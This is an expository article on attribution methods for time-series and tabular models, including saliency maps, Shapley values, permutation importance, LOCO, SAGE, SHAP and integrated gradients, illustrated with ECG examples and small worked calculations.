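# Saliency maps and feature importance as explanations for time-series models

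## Time series, tables and scores that explain a prediction

Saliency maps and feature importance both explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring parts of its input. A high score means that part contributed a lot to the output. Feature importance is used with tables, where every input is a named variable such as a patient's age. Saliency maps are common in image classification, where they colour each pixel by its weight in the decision, and researchers have also applied them to time series. Images and time series are fundamentally different kinds of data, as *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) points out, so saliency methods that work on images may not work on time series.

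### Tables, series and two tasks

A table has one row per case and one column per named variable. In a table of patients, the "age" column means the same thing in every row and holds exactly one value per patient. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2021) distinguishes tabular data from sequences by this single value per case.

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals. Each position in the sequence is a time step, and each variable measured is a channel. *Fast, Interpretable, and Deterministic Time Series Classification With a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) defines a series as *c* channels of *m* observations each, which form a *c* by *m* grid of numbers. A series is univariate if it has one channel and multivariate if it has more. Each number in the grid, the value of one channel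 at one time step, is a cell.

The example throughout is an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each lead, or view of the heart, gives one channel. Suppose a model receives three seconds from one lead at 100 measurements a second, along with the patient's age (68) and sex, and outputs a probability that the heart is not healthy. The recording supplies 300 cells, and age and sex are two columns of a table, so the model receives 302 numbers in total.

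The format is realistic. In *Using explainable AI to investigate electrocardiogram changes during healthy aging*, Ott, Schaubelt and colleagues (2023) used recordings of 1,095 healthy people and trained a neural network to predict a person's age group from three-second pieces at this same rate. They also computed a table from the recordings, with columns such as heart rate and the variability of the intervals between beats, and trained a second model on it. A model can therefore take data from the same heart as a time series or as a row in a table. It can also take both kinds of data together. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain models that use an ECG beat alongside the patient's age and sex, and they score all of these inputs on one scale.

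In classification, the model gives the whole input one label from a fixed list, such as "healthy" or "not healthy". In forecasting, it predicts later values of a series from earlier ones, such as the next second of the trace. *Series Saliency* (2020) applied saliency maps to forecasting, with scores spread over both time and channels. A forecast has a separate output for every future time step, and each output might need its own explanation.

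### Attribution, saliency map, feature importance

An attribution is any assignment of scores to parts of the input of a model. The term covers saliency maps and feature importance alike.

A saliency map is an attribution with one score per cell of one series, for one prediction. For the three-second recording, it has 300 scores, and one can lay them over the trace as colours. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) does this to mark the relevant stretches for a reader.

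Feature importance is an attribution with one score per column of a table. The scores can describe a single prediction or the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

A unit is whatever receives one score, and it can be larger than a cell. Cardiologists read a heartbeat as a sequence of waves: the P wave, the sharp spike of the QRS complex, and the T wave. Menadjiev and colleagues object that a map marking sample 137 as important may have the right location but leave out the pattern and its clinical meaning, so they score the waves. Some maps are coarser than they look. *CoLaX* (2026), a method for classifying series, prints a score for each time step, but it computes one score per segment and assigns it to every step inside. Its published scores also run from 0 to 1 with no sign, so a bright stretch may have pushed the prediction up or down. It helps to check a map's unit and whether its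 scores are signed before interpreting the colours.

An attribution is also narrower than a causal claim. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most methods compute associations relative to some reference, and that these are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. If age gets a large score in the heartbeat example, the score describes how the model treats the number 68, not how ageing affects the heart.

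Papers use the terms "saliency map" and "feature importance" inconsistently. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) computes one score per channel per time step and refers to "feature importance over time". *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) calls scores for single observations "instance-wise feature importance". *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) uses "importance" for the set of numbers and "saliency map" for a picture of them. Even "feature" can mean a channel, a cell or a column, depending on the paper. Spinnato and colleagues distinguish the two terms. They turn each series into a row of a table whose columns count how often certain short patterns occur, call the scores of those columns feature importance, and reserve "saliency map"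 for scores on the original time steps. Whatever a paper calls its own scores, the sections below use "saliency map" for scores on cells and "feature importance" for scores on columns.

### One patient or all of them, the prediction or the error

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods all work by removing part of the input and observing how the model's behaviour changes. The methods differ in how they remove it, which behaviour they measure, and how they combine the measurements into a score for each unit.

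The behaviour being explained can be a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis (a local explanation), or the model's behaviour across a dataset (a global explanation). Either kind of explanation can measure the effect on the model's output or on its error, meaning the distance between the output and the right answer. For the heartbeat model, the combinations are as follows.

| | Effect on the prediction | Effect on the error |
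|---|---|---|
| Local | Which inputs raised or lowered this patient's probability? | Which inputs brought the model nearer to this patient's true diagnosis? |
| Global | Which inputs move the output most across all patients? | Which inputs does the model need for its accuracy across all patients? |

Measuring a feature's effect on the prediction and measuring its effect on the error can lead to opposite conclusions about the same input. Suppose the 68-year-old is healthy, but the model gives a 0.90 probability of illness and would have given a lower one without the patient's age. Age then has a positive score for its effect on the prediction, even though it made the prediction less accurate. Measuring the effect on the error requires the true diagnosis, which nobody has yet for a new patient.

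Something similar happens with global scores. A model may have learned to rely on a column of pure noise during training. That column gets a large score for its effect on the output because it changes the predictions, but it doesn't improve accuracy on new patients.

### What stands in for a missing input

Most models need all their inputs, as Covert and colleagues note, and the heartbeat model will not run on 301 numbers. To test what happens without the patient's age, a method has to put some other number in its place. This substitute is the filler, which many papers call a baseline or a reference.

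Sarpong and Commey list the usual filler values: zero, the population average, a value from a randomly chosen training example, or one suited to the data type, such as a blurred version of an image. Some methods draw many fillers and average the model's outputs over them.

The choice of filler can change a score completely. In a toy model whose output rises by 0.01 for each year of age, the 68-year-old's age contributes 0.68 if the filler is 0. It contributes 0.18 if the filler is 50, the average age in a hypothetical dataset, and nothing if the filler is an average age of 68. All three scores are correct, but the first is relative to a newborn and the other two are relative to a person of average age, so readers need to know the filler to interpret the score.

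The neutral value is even less clear for a stretch of a time series. Setting a second of an ECG to zero produces a flat line, which is itself an alarming reading. Menadjiev and colleagues argue that a stretch of series has no canonical "off" state, and that the arbitrary choice of a flat line, noise or an artificial signal often dominates the resulting explanation. They use a generator to produce a plausible replacement wave, with the aim of keeping the altered input on-manifold, meaning that it still looks like real data. A heartbeat with a flat gap where the spike should be is off-manifold, and the model's training data may have contained nothing like it.

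A method can draw fillers without regard to the inputs it has kept, or it can draw fillers that fit them. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two procedures are sure to agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, and neighbouring cells of a heartbeat are not. Suppose that older patients in the data tend to have lower spikes, and that the model reads the spike and ignores age. Given an older patient's age, a method that fits its fillers to the kept inputs will fill in a lower spike. The output changes, and the method credits age with information that the model took from the spike. Drawing fillers without regard to the kept inputs avoids this, but it produces combinations that no real patient would show.

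### The Shapley value

After computing the model's output for different subsets of the units, a method has to combine those outputs into one score for each unit. The most popular rule for this among the methods that Covert and colleagues surveyed is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In an attribution, the players are the units and the payoff is the model's output.

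An example with two players shows how it works. Leave the patient's sex fixed, and treat the whole recording as one player and the age as the other. Suppose the model gives these probabilities of illness:

| Recording | Age | Output |
|---|---|---|
| filler | filler | 0.20 |
| real | filler | 0.60 |
| filler | real | 0.30 |
| real | real | 0.90 |

Adding the recording first raises the output by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60, and then adding the age raises it by 0.30, to 0.90. In the opposite order, the age adds 0.10 and the recording adds 0.60. The Shapley value of each player is its average gain over the two orders, which is (0.40 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.50 for the recording and (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20 for the age. These values sum to 0.70, the difference between the real prediction (0.90) and the output with fillers only (0.20).

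The scores from simpler rules do not add up in this way. Removing each player from the full pair and measuring the loss gives the recording 0.60 and the age 0.30, for a total of 0.90, which is too much. Adding each player alone to the fillers gives 0.40 and 0.10, for a total of 0.50, which is too little. Both totals are wrong because 0.20 of the output appears only when the real recording and the real age are both present. The same spike may raise the model's output more for an older patient, for example. The Shapley value splits this joint part evenly between the recording and the age.

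With more units the rule stays the same. Write v(S) for the output when the units in the set S have their real values and all others have fillers. The Shapley value of unit *i* is then

φ(*i*) = the average, over all orders of the units, of v(P ∪ {*i*}) − v(P),

where P is the set of units that come before *i* in the order. The cost grows fast, because *d* units have 2^*d* subsets. Treating each of the 302 inputs of the heartbeat model as a player would give more than 10^90 of them. In practice methods estimate the average from a sample of random orders, or else they use fewer and larger units. Three waves, the background between them, age and sex make six units and only 64 subsets.

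The arithmetic is exact, but its result depends on every choice made before it. For example, a different filler changes the four outputs in the table, which changes the Shapley values.

### Faithful to the model, plausible to a person

An attribution can be good in two separate senses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right, and that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the highlights resemble those people would have drawn.

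The heartbeat model could learn to rely on a faint hum from the recording machine if the hospital with the sicker patients used an older device. A saliency map that highlights the QRS spike would then look right to a cardiologist but mislead them about the model. A faithful map would highlight the quiet stretches between beats, where the hum is clearest. It would look wrong to the cardiologist, even though it would let somebody catch the defect.

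Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar thought experiment, in which an explanation system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users get better at their task because they can recognize a wrong answer by its silly-looking explanation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Expert approval isn't evidence either, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to mistake a useful or convincing explanation for a faithful one when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and believes that the reasons shown beside it are the ones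 the model used.

We can often tell in advance which inputs are informative for a task, but that isn't enough to judge whether a saliency map is faithful. Ismail and colleagues point out that a model can predict accurately without using all the informative inputs. If the spike and the T wave in an ECG both reveal the illness, the model may use only one of them, and a faithful map will then not highlight the other.

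Researchers assess faithfulness through proxies because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be impossible because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something. They suggest that researchers ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

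## What feature importance measures in tabular data

Several columns of a table often carry nearly the same information. For example, a table computed from ECG recordings might list both the heart rate and the average time between beats, and a model could predict equally well from either. Feature importance measures differ in how they treat such columns, so two measures can rank the same columns differently even when both are calculated correctly. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) used 731 days of bike rental data with 12 columns, such as temperature and season, to train one model and score its columns with two popular measures. Several columns were in the top six on both measures, but in a different order.

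In a smaller example, the outcome Y equals X1 plus random noise of variance σ². X1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and X2 is almost a copy of it, equal to X1 plus a measurement error of variance 0.01. All of these are normally distributed. The model uses the value of X1 as its prediction of Y and ignores X2.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after someone shuffles one column. The analyst first measures the error on rows that the model did not see in training. They then shuffle the values of column *j* among the rows, leave every other column and the outcomes in place, run the same model again and subtract the first error from the second. In symbols,

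PI(*j*) = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where E is the average over rows, L is the loss (the error on one row), X̃ⱼ is the shuffled column and X₋ⱼ stands for all the other columns. The rows should be new to the model because, as Ewald and colleagues warn, columns of random noise can look important on training data.

In the example, the model's squared error is σ² before shuffling. Shuffling X1 gives each row the value X1′ of some other row, and the error becomes E[(X1 + noise − X1′)²] = 1 + 1 + σ², a rise of 2. Shuffling X2 doesn't change the error, so X2 scores 0.

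Shuffling X1 raises the error by 2, twice as much as having no information about X1. A model without that information would predict the average, 0, and its error would be 1 + σ², a rise of 1. Shuffling raises the error more because the model still uses X1 to make its prediction, but the value now comes from another row.

### Leave-one-covariate-out

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, removes the column before training. The analyst trains one model on all the columns and a second on all except column *j*, using the same learning procedure, and compares their errors on new rows:

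LOCO(*j*) = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where f₋ⱼ is the retrained model. Without X1, the new model learns to predict from X2 and its error rises by only about 0.01. Without X2, it carries on using X1 and the error does not rise at all. LOCO therefore gives about 0 to both columns, including the one that the original model depends on completely.

Both measures are correct, but they describe different events. Suppose X1 comes from a sensor. If the sensor starts to return values from the wrong patients while the model is in service, predictions will get much worse, and permutation importance measures by how much. If the hospital stops buying the sensor and trains a new model without it, the new model will predict almost as well, and LOCO measures the small difference.

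The LOCO scores would mislead a hospital that took them to mean it could drop both columns. Removing X1 and X2 together raises the error by 1, which is everything the table can explain. Ewald and colleagues describe a version of LOCO that removes a group of columns before retraining, and it would give this pair a score of 1.

Permutation importance has a different weakness when columns duplicate each other, because its scores depend on which of them the model uses. Another training run could produce a model that uses X2 instead of X1, with an error only 0.01 higher. The scores would then be 0 for X1 and about 2 for X2. A third model that averages the two columns would give each a score of about 0.5. Models with almost the same accuracy can rely on different columns, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. One remedy that Ewald and colleagues review is to compute a column's score in many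 models of similar accuracy and report the range. For X1 that range would run from 0 to about 2, while its LOCO score would stay near 0 whichever of the three models we started with.

### SAGE and SHAP

Permutation importance and LOCO both remove one column while all the others stay available. SAGE and SHAP use the Shapley value, so they also measure what a column adds when some or all of the others are missing.

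SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides a model's performance among the columns. Write f_S for the model's average output when the columns in the set S have their real values and fillers replace the rest. The payoff of S is the improvement over always predicting the average:

v(S) = E[L(Y, average prediction)] − E[L(Y, f_S)].

The SAGE value of column *j* is its Shapley value for this payoff. Analysts estimate it by adding columns in random orders, on a random sample of rows, and recording how much each added column lowers the error. The scores sum to the model's total gain over the average prediction, and in the example that gain is 1.

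SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the same rule to a single prediction. Its payoff is f_S for one row, as in the earlier example of the recording and the age, so the scores can be positive or negative, and they sum to the difference between that row's prediction and the average prediction. The rule also works with time steps instead of columns.

Analysts usually rank columns globally by averaging the absolute values of their SHAP scores over many rows, because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) points out that this ranking doesn't require true outcomes, whereas SAGE averages Shapley values computed on each row's loss. Mean absolute SHAP therefore measures how much a column changes the predictions, while SAGE measures how much it improves them. The column of pure noise mentioned earlier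 would rank high only by mean absolute SHAP.

### Marginal and conditional removal

All of these measures except LOCO replace a removed column's values with filler values. Marginal removal draws the filler without regard to the remaining columns, while conditional removal draws a filler that fits them. Ordinary shuffling is marginal, so it can produce an off-manifold row such as X1 = 2 with X2 = −1. Conditional removal would fill X1 in that row with a value close to −1.

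Drawing a value for column *j* that fits the other columns requires an extra model. One common procedure predicts column *j* from the other columns and adds the prediction error from a randomly chosen row. This works when the size and spread of the errors do not depend on the other columns.

The example's scores differ considerably between the two kinds of removal. The SHAP rows below are for a single case in which X1 and X2 both equal 2.

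| Measure | Removal | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | marginal | 2 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | conditional | 0.02 | 0 |
| LOCO | retraining | 0.01 | 0 |
| SAGE | marginal | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE | conditional | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| SHAP, one case | marginal | 2 | 0 |
| SHAP, one case | conditional | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With conditional removal, SAGE and SHAP give almost half of the credit to X2, a column the model never uses. If X2 comes first in the order and equals 2, X1 is nearly certain to be about 2 as well, so the value fitted to replace X1 moves the output almost to its final value. Adding the real X1 then changes almost nothing. If X1 comes first, it gets all the credit, and the Shapley value averages the two orders.

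*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes this choice as "true to the data vs true to the model", a phrase it credits to a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues. A score that is true to the model gives no credit to a column the model ignores, and marginal removal has this property. A score that is true to the data gives credit to any column that carries the predictive information, even if the model gets that information from another column. An auditor checking whether a lending model uses postcodes needs the first kind, while a biologist studying which measurements relate to a disease may prefer the second.

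The slogan omits that a column's score depends on which other columns are present. Conditional permutation importance also uses fitted fillers, but it gives X2 exactly 0. It removes each column while the other copy is still present, so only information that no other column holds can raise the score. At the other extreme, leave-one-covariate-in trains a model on each column alone and compares it with the average prediction, which gives X1 a score of 1 and X2 a score of 0.99. Conditional SAGE lies between these extremes because it averages over every position a column can take in the order.

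The table also shows that X1's conditional permutation score is twice its LOCO score. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that under squared error, the LOCO score and half the conditional permutation score generally estimate the same quantity, the variance that remains in the best possible prediction once all the other columns are known. For a linear model, this equals the squared coefficient of column *j* times the part of the column's variance that the others cannot predict. X1 has a coefficient of 1, but because another column nearly copies it, its unpredictable variance is only about 0.01, so both scores are close to zero.

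They conclude that the usual grouping of measures by technique (shuffling, averaging or retraining) hides which ones estimate the same quantity. This is true for the ideal quantities, but with limited data the technique still matters because retraining adds random variation from a second training run.

### What a score permits one to conclude about the data

Researchers often use a model's importance scores to learn about the world that produced the data. Ewald and colleagues studied when this is legitimate, and they separate two claims that are easy to confuse: that a column may carry information about the outcome on its own, and that it may carry information beyond what the other columns provide. For example, a doctor might ask whether a blood marker has any link to a disease, or whether the clinic needs to measure it given all the other markers.

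Neither claim implies the other. X2 in the example is a good predictor on its own but adds nothing to X1. The reverse happens when two fair coins are tossed and Y is 1 if exactly one lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict Y, but the two together determine it.

Ewald and colleagues prove which conclusions follow from a score other than zero:

| Non-zero score | What follows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
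| Permutation importance | The column has a link to the outcome on its own | Among cases with the same outcome, the column is independent of the other columns |
| Conditional permutation importance | The column adds information to all the others | None |
| LOCO | The column adds information to all the others | Both models are the best possible for their loss |
| Conditional SAGE | The column adds information to at least one set of the others, possibly the empty set | The model is the best possible for its loss |

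The condition for permutation importance rarely holds in real tables, and without it a column unrelated to Y can receive a positive score. Suppose Y is unrelated to both columns, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model outputs X1 − X2. The output is always 0, which is the best available prediction, and the error is 1. After X1 is shuffled, the columns no longer cancel and the error rises to 3. X1 therefore gets a score of 2, the same as in the first example, where it was the only source of information about Y.

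This can happen with ordinary trained models too. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows with five columns. The first two columns were nearly identical and unrelated to the outcome. Their linear model contained the terms 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2, which cancel on the original rows, but permutation importance rated both columns as relevant.

A column can score zero even when the outcome depends on it. For example, the column may determine only how widely the outcome scatters around its average. The best model under squared error predicts that average, so it doesn't use the column.

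Ewald and colleagues wrote that they could not give clear guidance on marginal SAGE. They did analyse its simplest component, the score for one column alone with all the others averaged out. Assuming independent columns and the best possible model, they linked this score to the column's own association with the outcome and judged it unsuitable for determining whether the column adds anything to the others.

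Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute that reading. They propose, as a minimum requirement for any importance measure, that a column should score zero exactly when it adds no information to the others. The best possible model does not use such a column, so its predictions stay the same when marginal removal replaces the column's values. Marginal SAGE and permutation importance therefore both give it zero. Conditional SAGE fails the requirement. If two normally distributed columns have a correlation of 0.6 and only the first affects the outcome, it still gives the second 18% of the credit. The names are misleading because marginal SAGE detects whether a column adds information given the others, while conditional SAGE also credits columns for information they share.

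The correction holds for the ideal model, assuming that the outcome is a function of the columns plus independent noise (or the equivalent for a yes-or-no outcome) and that no column is an exact function of the others. The second assumption rules out the X1 − X2 counterexample but not the fitted model with two cancelling terms. Reyero Lobo and colleagues would count the latter as an estimation error that should fade with more data, and they tested many kinds of model to support this expectation. In one simulation with ten correlated columns and 5,000 rows, only conditional SAGE and the measures that score a column on its own gave importance to an irrelevant column. They acknowledge that permutation importance has no fully valid significance test yet, so a small positive score on a finite table remains hard to interpret.

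A redundant column has a single-column payoff of zero, but a zero payoff does not prove that a column is redundant, so their claim is too strong for single columns. In the coin example, revealing the first coin and averaging over the second leaves the prediction at one half, so the first coin scores 0 even though Y is unpredictable without it. The full marginal SAGE value avoids this error because it also includes the effect of revealing the first coin after the second.

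Whether redundant columns deserve credit depends on how the scores will be used. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) accept that LOCO is suitable for choosing which columns to collect or keep, since there is little use in collecting the same information twice. They argue that it is poorly suited to interpretation. Genes that work together have correlated activity, so LOCO can give each of them almost no credit even when the group carries a strong signal. Their method transforms the columns into independent ones, scores those, and divides each score among the original columns in proportion to how strongly they depend on that independent column. In the X1 and X2 example, it would split the credit almost equally, as conditional SAGE does.

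Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that sharing importance among correlated columns inflates the scores of irrelevant ones and leads to false discoveries. This objection is strong when someone will spend money following up each highly ranked column as if it had its own effect, but weaker when the aim is to describe which columns contain a signal. LOCO scores for groups of correlated columns partly address both concerns because they show the shared signal without crediting it to any single column.

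### Errors in the estimates

All these arguments concern scores computed with ideal models and unlimited data. Actual models fall short of the best possible accuracy, and Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, worked out how the shortfall carries over into the scores. Call a model's excess risk the amount by which its expected error exceeds that of the best possible model. For LOCO,

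estimated score − true score = (excess risk of the model without *j*) − (excess risk of the full model) + sampling error.

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of rows n grows. The excess risk of a flexible model often shrinks more slowly, so it can become the larger source of error. If the two excess risks in the small example differed by 0.05, that difference would be five times the true LOCO score of 0.01 for X1, and the estimate could easily be negative.

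Paillard and colleagues show that when LOCO or SAGE scores are unstable, averaging the predictions of several models and scoring the combined model works better than the usual method of scoring each model and averaging the scores. Averaging the predictions lowers the excess risk, while averaging the scores only reduces their random variation and preserves the typical excess risk of the individual models. In simulations with 20 columns, the combined model gave more accurate scores and separated relevant from irrelevant columns better. The advantage was small for permutation importance, which uses the same model before and after shuffling, so most of the excess risk cancels.

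They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. An ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variance, against an average of 54% for its members. The ensemble's LOCO scores highlighted two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, whereas the error bars of the averaged scores largely overlapped zero. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the true scores and the two proteins stand out partly because they are biologically plausible. The advice also assumes that the goal is to learn about the data. Someone auditing a single model already in use has to score that model, even if its excess risk is high.

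SHAP also introduces error by sampling orders and fillers at random. Goldwasser and Hooker show on census data that a second run can return a different set of top five columns for the same prediction. Their procedures keep sampling until the top ranks are correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This limits the sampling error, but the ranks still depend on the choice of filler.

### Between one row and the whole table

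Even an exact SHAP value can give credit to a column that played no part in the prediction. Amoukou and Brunel show this for models that apply different formulas in different regions of the data. Suppose a model outputs column A for patients recorded on an old machine and column B for patients recorded on a new one. Each machine recorded half of the patients, A and B both average 0, and all the columns are independent. For a patient on the old machine with A = 1 and B = 4, the model outputs 1. B has no influence on that output, but its SHAP value is 1.

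SHAP nevertheless gives B a score of 1, A a score of 0.75 and the machine a score of −0.75. In half of the orders, B is added before the machine. The machine column then still holds a filler value, which is the new machine half of the time, so adding B raises the average output by 2. In the other half of the orders, B adds nothing, so its average contribution is 1. Marginal and conditional removal give the same result because the columns are independent.

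The score is arguably a correct account of how this patient differs from a random one, since B would have mattered on the other machine, but it is a poor measure of what the model used for this patient. Global measures would indicate that the model uses A and B about equally, which is true across the whole table but not for any individual patient.

Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, scores features separately for different regions of the data. It first retrains the model without each column in turn and records how much worse the prediction for each row becomes, which gives each row a list of losses, one per column. It then clusters rows with similar lists and averages the LOCO scores within each group. A new row gets the scores of the group whose members are nearest to it in the original columns. In the two-machine example, B would score about zero in a group of old-machine patients.

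The approach needs true outcomes and one retrained model per column. Rows with similar lists of losses can have very different values in the original columns, so the last step may assign a new patient to the wrong group. Because the scores within a region are still LOCO scores, two near-copies such as X1 and X2 would both get scores near zero in every region.

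## How a saliency map for a time series is computed

The methods in this section vary the input and leave the model unchanged, whereas LOCO retrains the model. For the three-second ECG, these methods score 300 cells. They differ in how many cells they change at once, how far they change them, and what they replace the real values with.

Two small models make the differences visible. Each receives two cells, x1 and x2, both equal to 1, and the filler is 0. The product model outputs x1·x2, so it needs both cells. The maximum model outputs the larger of the two, so either cell is enough. Both models output 1 for the real input and 0 for the filler, yet the methods divide that difference of 1 in quite different ways:

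| Method | Scores for x1·x2 | Scores for max(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | undefined at an exact tie |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | undefined at an exact tie |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Learned mask | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 |

### Gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a cell is the rate at which the output changes when that cell changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Neural network software can compute the gradients for all 300 cells with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Of all saliency maps, this one takes the least computation. It requires access to the network's internals but no filler.

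A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a cell's value, not how much the cell contributes to the output. Gradients in a multivariate series are also hard to compare, since one might be per millivolt and another per heartbeat per minute. A common remedy is to multiply each gradient by the cell's value, by analogy with a linear model, where the coefficient times the value gives the variable's contribution. In the product model, x1 and x2 are both 1, so each gradient is 1 and each cell scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1. Sarpong and Commey note that the scores are guaranteed to add up correctly only for linear models. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) adds that multiplying by the input implicitly chooses a filler of zero.

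Gradients also miss contributions when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input model, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so it assigns the input no importance, even though the input alone produced the output. A heartbeat model that already gives illness a probability of 99% may behave in the same way, since small changes to the spike no longer affect its output.

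*Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark of attribution methods on time series, describes gradient maps as noisy. SmoothGrad, a method from image classification, reduces this noise by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so the cleaner map describes a slightly different model from the one in use.

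In the maximum model, the gradient depends only on which cell is larger. If x = (1, 0.99), the whole score goes to x1, and if x = (0.99, 1), it goes to x2. A measurement error of one percent can therefore move the whole score from one cell to its neighbour.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat-spot problem by adding up gradients along a route from the filler to the real input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of cell *i* as

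IG(*i*) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the real series, x′ is the filler series and α runs from 0 to 1. In practice, the analyst creates a sequence of series that lead in equal steps from x′ to x, computes the gradient at each one, averages the gradients for each cell, and multiplies the average by the difference between the cell's real value and its filler. The result is one signed score per cell.

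In the product model with filler 0, both cells equal α at every point along the route. The gradient for x1 is the value of x2, which is α. This gradient averages 1/2 over the route, and multiplying by 1 − 0 gives x1 a score of 1/2, the same as x2.

These scores add up to 1, and they always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the filler. This property is called completeness:

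sum of IG(*i*) over all cells = f(x) − f(x′).

The scores add up to the total change in output because each small step along the route changes the output by the sum, over all cells, of the cell's gradient times the change in its value. A cell's score is the total of its terms from all the steps. In the earlier heartbeat example, the output was 0.90 with the real recording and 0.30 with a filler recording, using the patient's real age in both cases. The 300 scores would add up to 0.60, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. If the sum is far off, the analyst needs more steps.

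Sarpong and Commey point out that every smooth route from the filler to the input gives scores with the same total, as completeness requires, but the individual scores depend on the route. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it is the only single route that always gives equal scores to cells that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the model.

The method takes an estimated 20 to 300 gradient computations regardless of the number of cells, which makes it practical for long recordings. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses it to score every time point of every lead, and *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses it with 100 steps on recordings of brain activity.

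### How a reading of zero loses its credit

The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline, the reference value each cell is compared with. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits a cell's score into two factors: the difference between the cell's value and its baseline, and the gradient accumulated along the path between them. A cell whose value equals its baseline therefore scores zero, however strongly the model responds to it.

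Suppose a model detects missed heartbeats from the height *a* of one beat and the height *b* of the next, and outputs a·(1 − b). For a patient whose second beat is missing, a = 1 and b = 0, so the output is 1. If the filler is zero, replacing *b* leaves the output unchanged, while replacing *a* lowers it to 0. So *b* scores 0 and *a* scores 1, even though the missing beat is the whole reason for the high output. If the filler is a normal trace with a = 1 and b = 1, replacing *b* lowers the output to 0 and replacing *a* changes nothing, so the scores are reversed.

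With a zero filler, occlusion and Shapley values give no credit to a value that is already zero, because replacing it with zero leaves the input unchanged. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* explains that any filler is also a possible real value, so the calculation cannot distinguish a missing input from a real one that equals the filler. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) shows that image maps computed with a black filler mostly fail to highlight dark objects. In time series, analysts often rescale each channel so that its average is zero, and a zero filler then gives little or no credit to ordinary readings near that average.

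Integrated gradients gives no credit to a reading that equals the filler, but other fillers can change which readings are affected or reduce the effect. The EEG comparison ran the method once with zeros and once with random noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. Noise rarely equals a real reading, but the SmoothTaylor paper objects that uniform noise is as unlike real data as a black image. Expected gradients, an extension of integrated gradients, draws many real examples from the data, uses each as a filler and averages the scores. A normal reading then gets some credit whenever the drawn examples differ from it.

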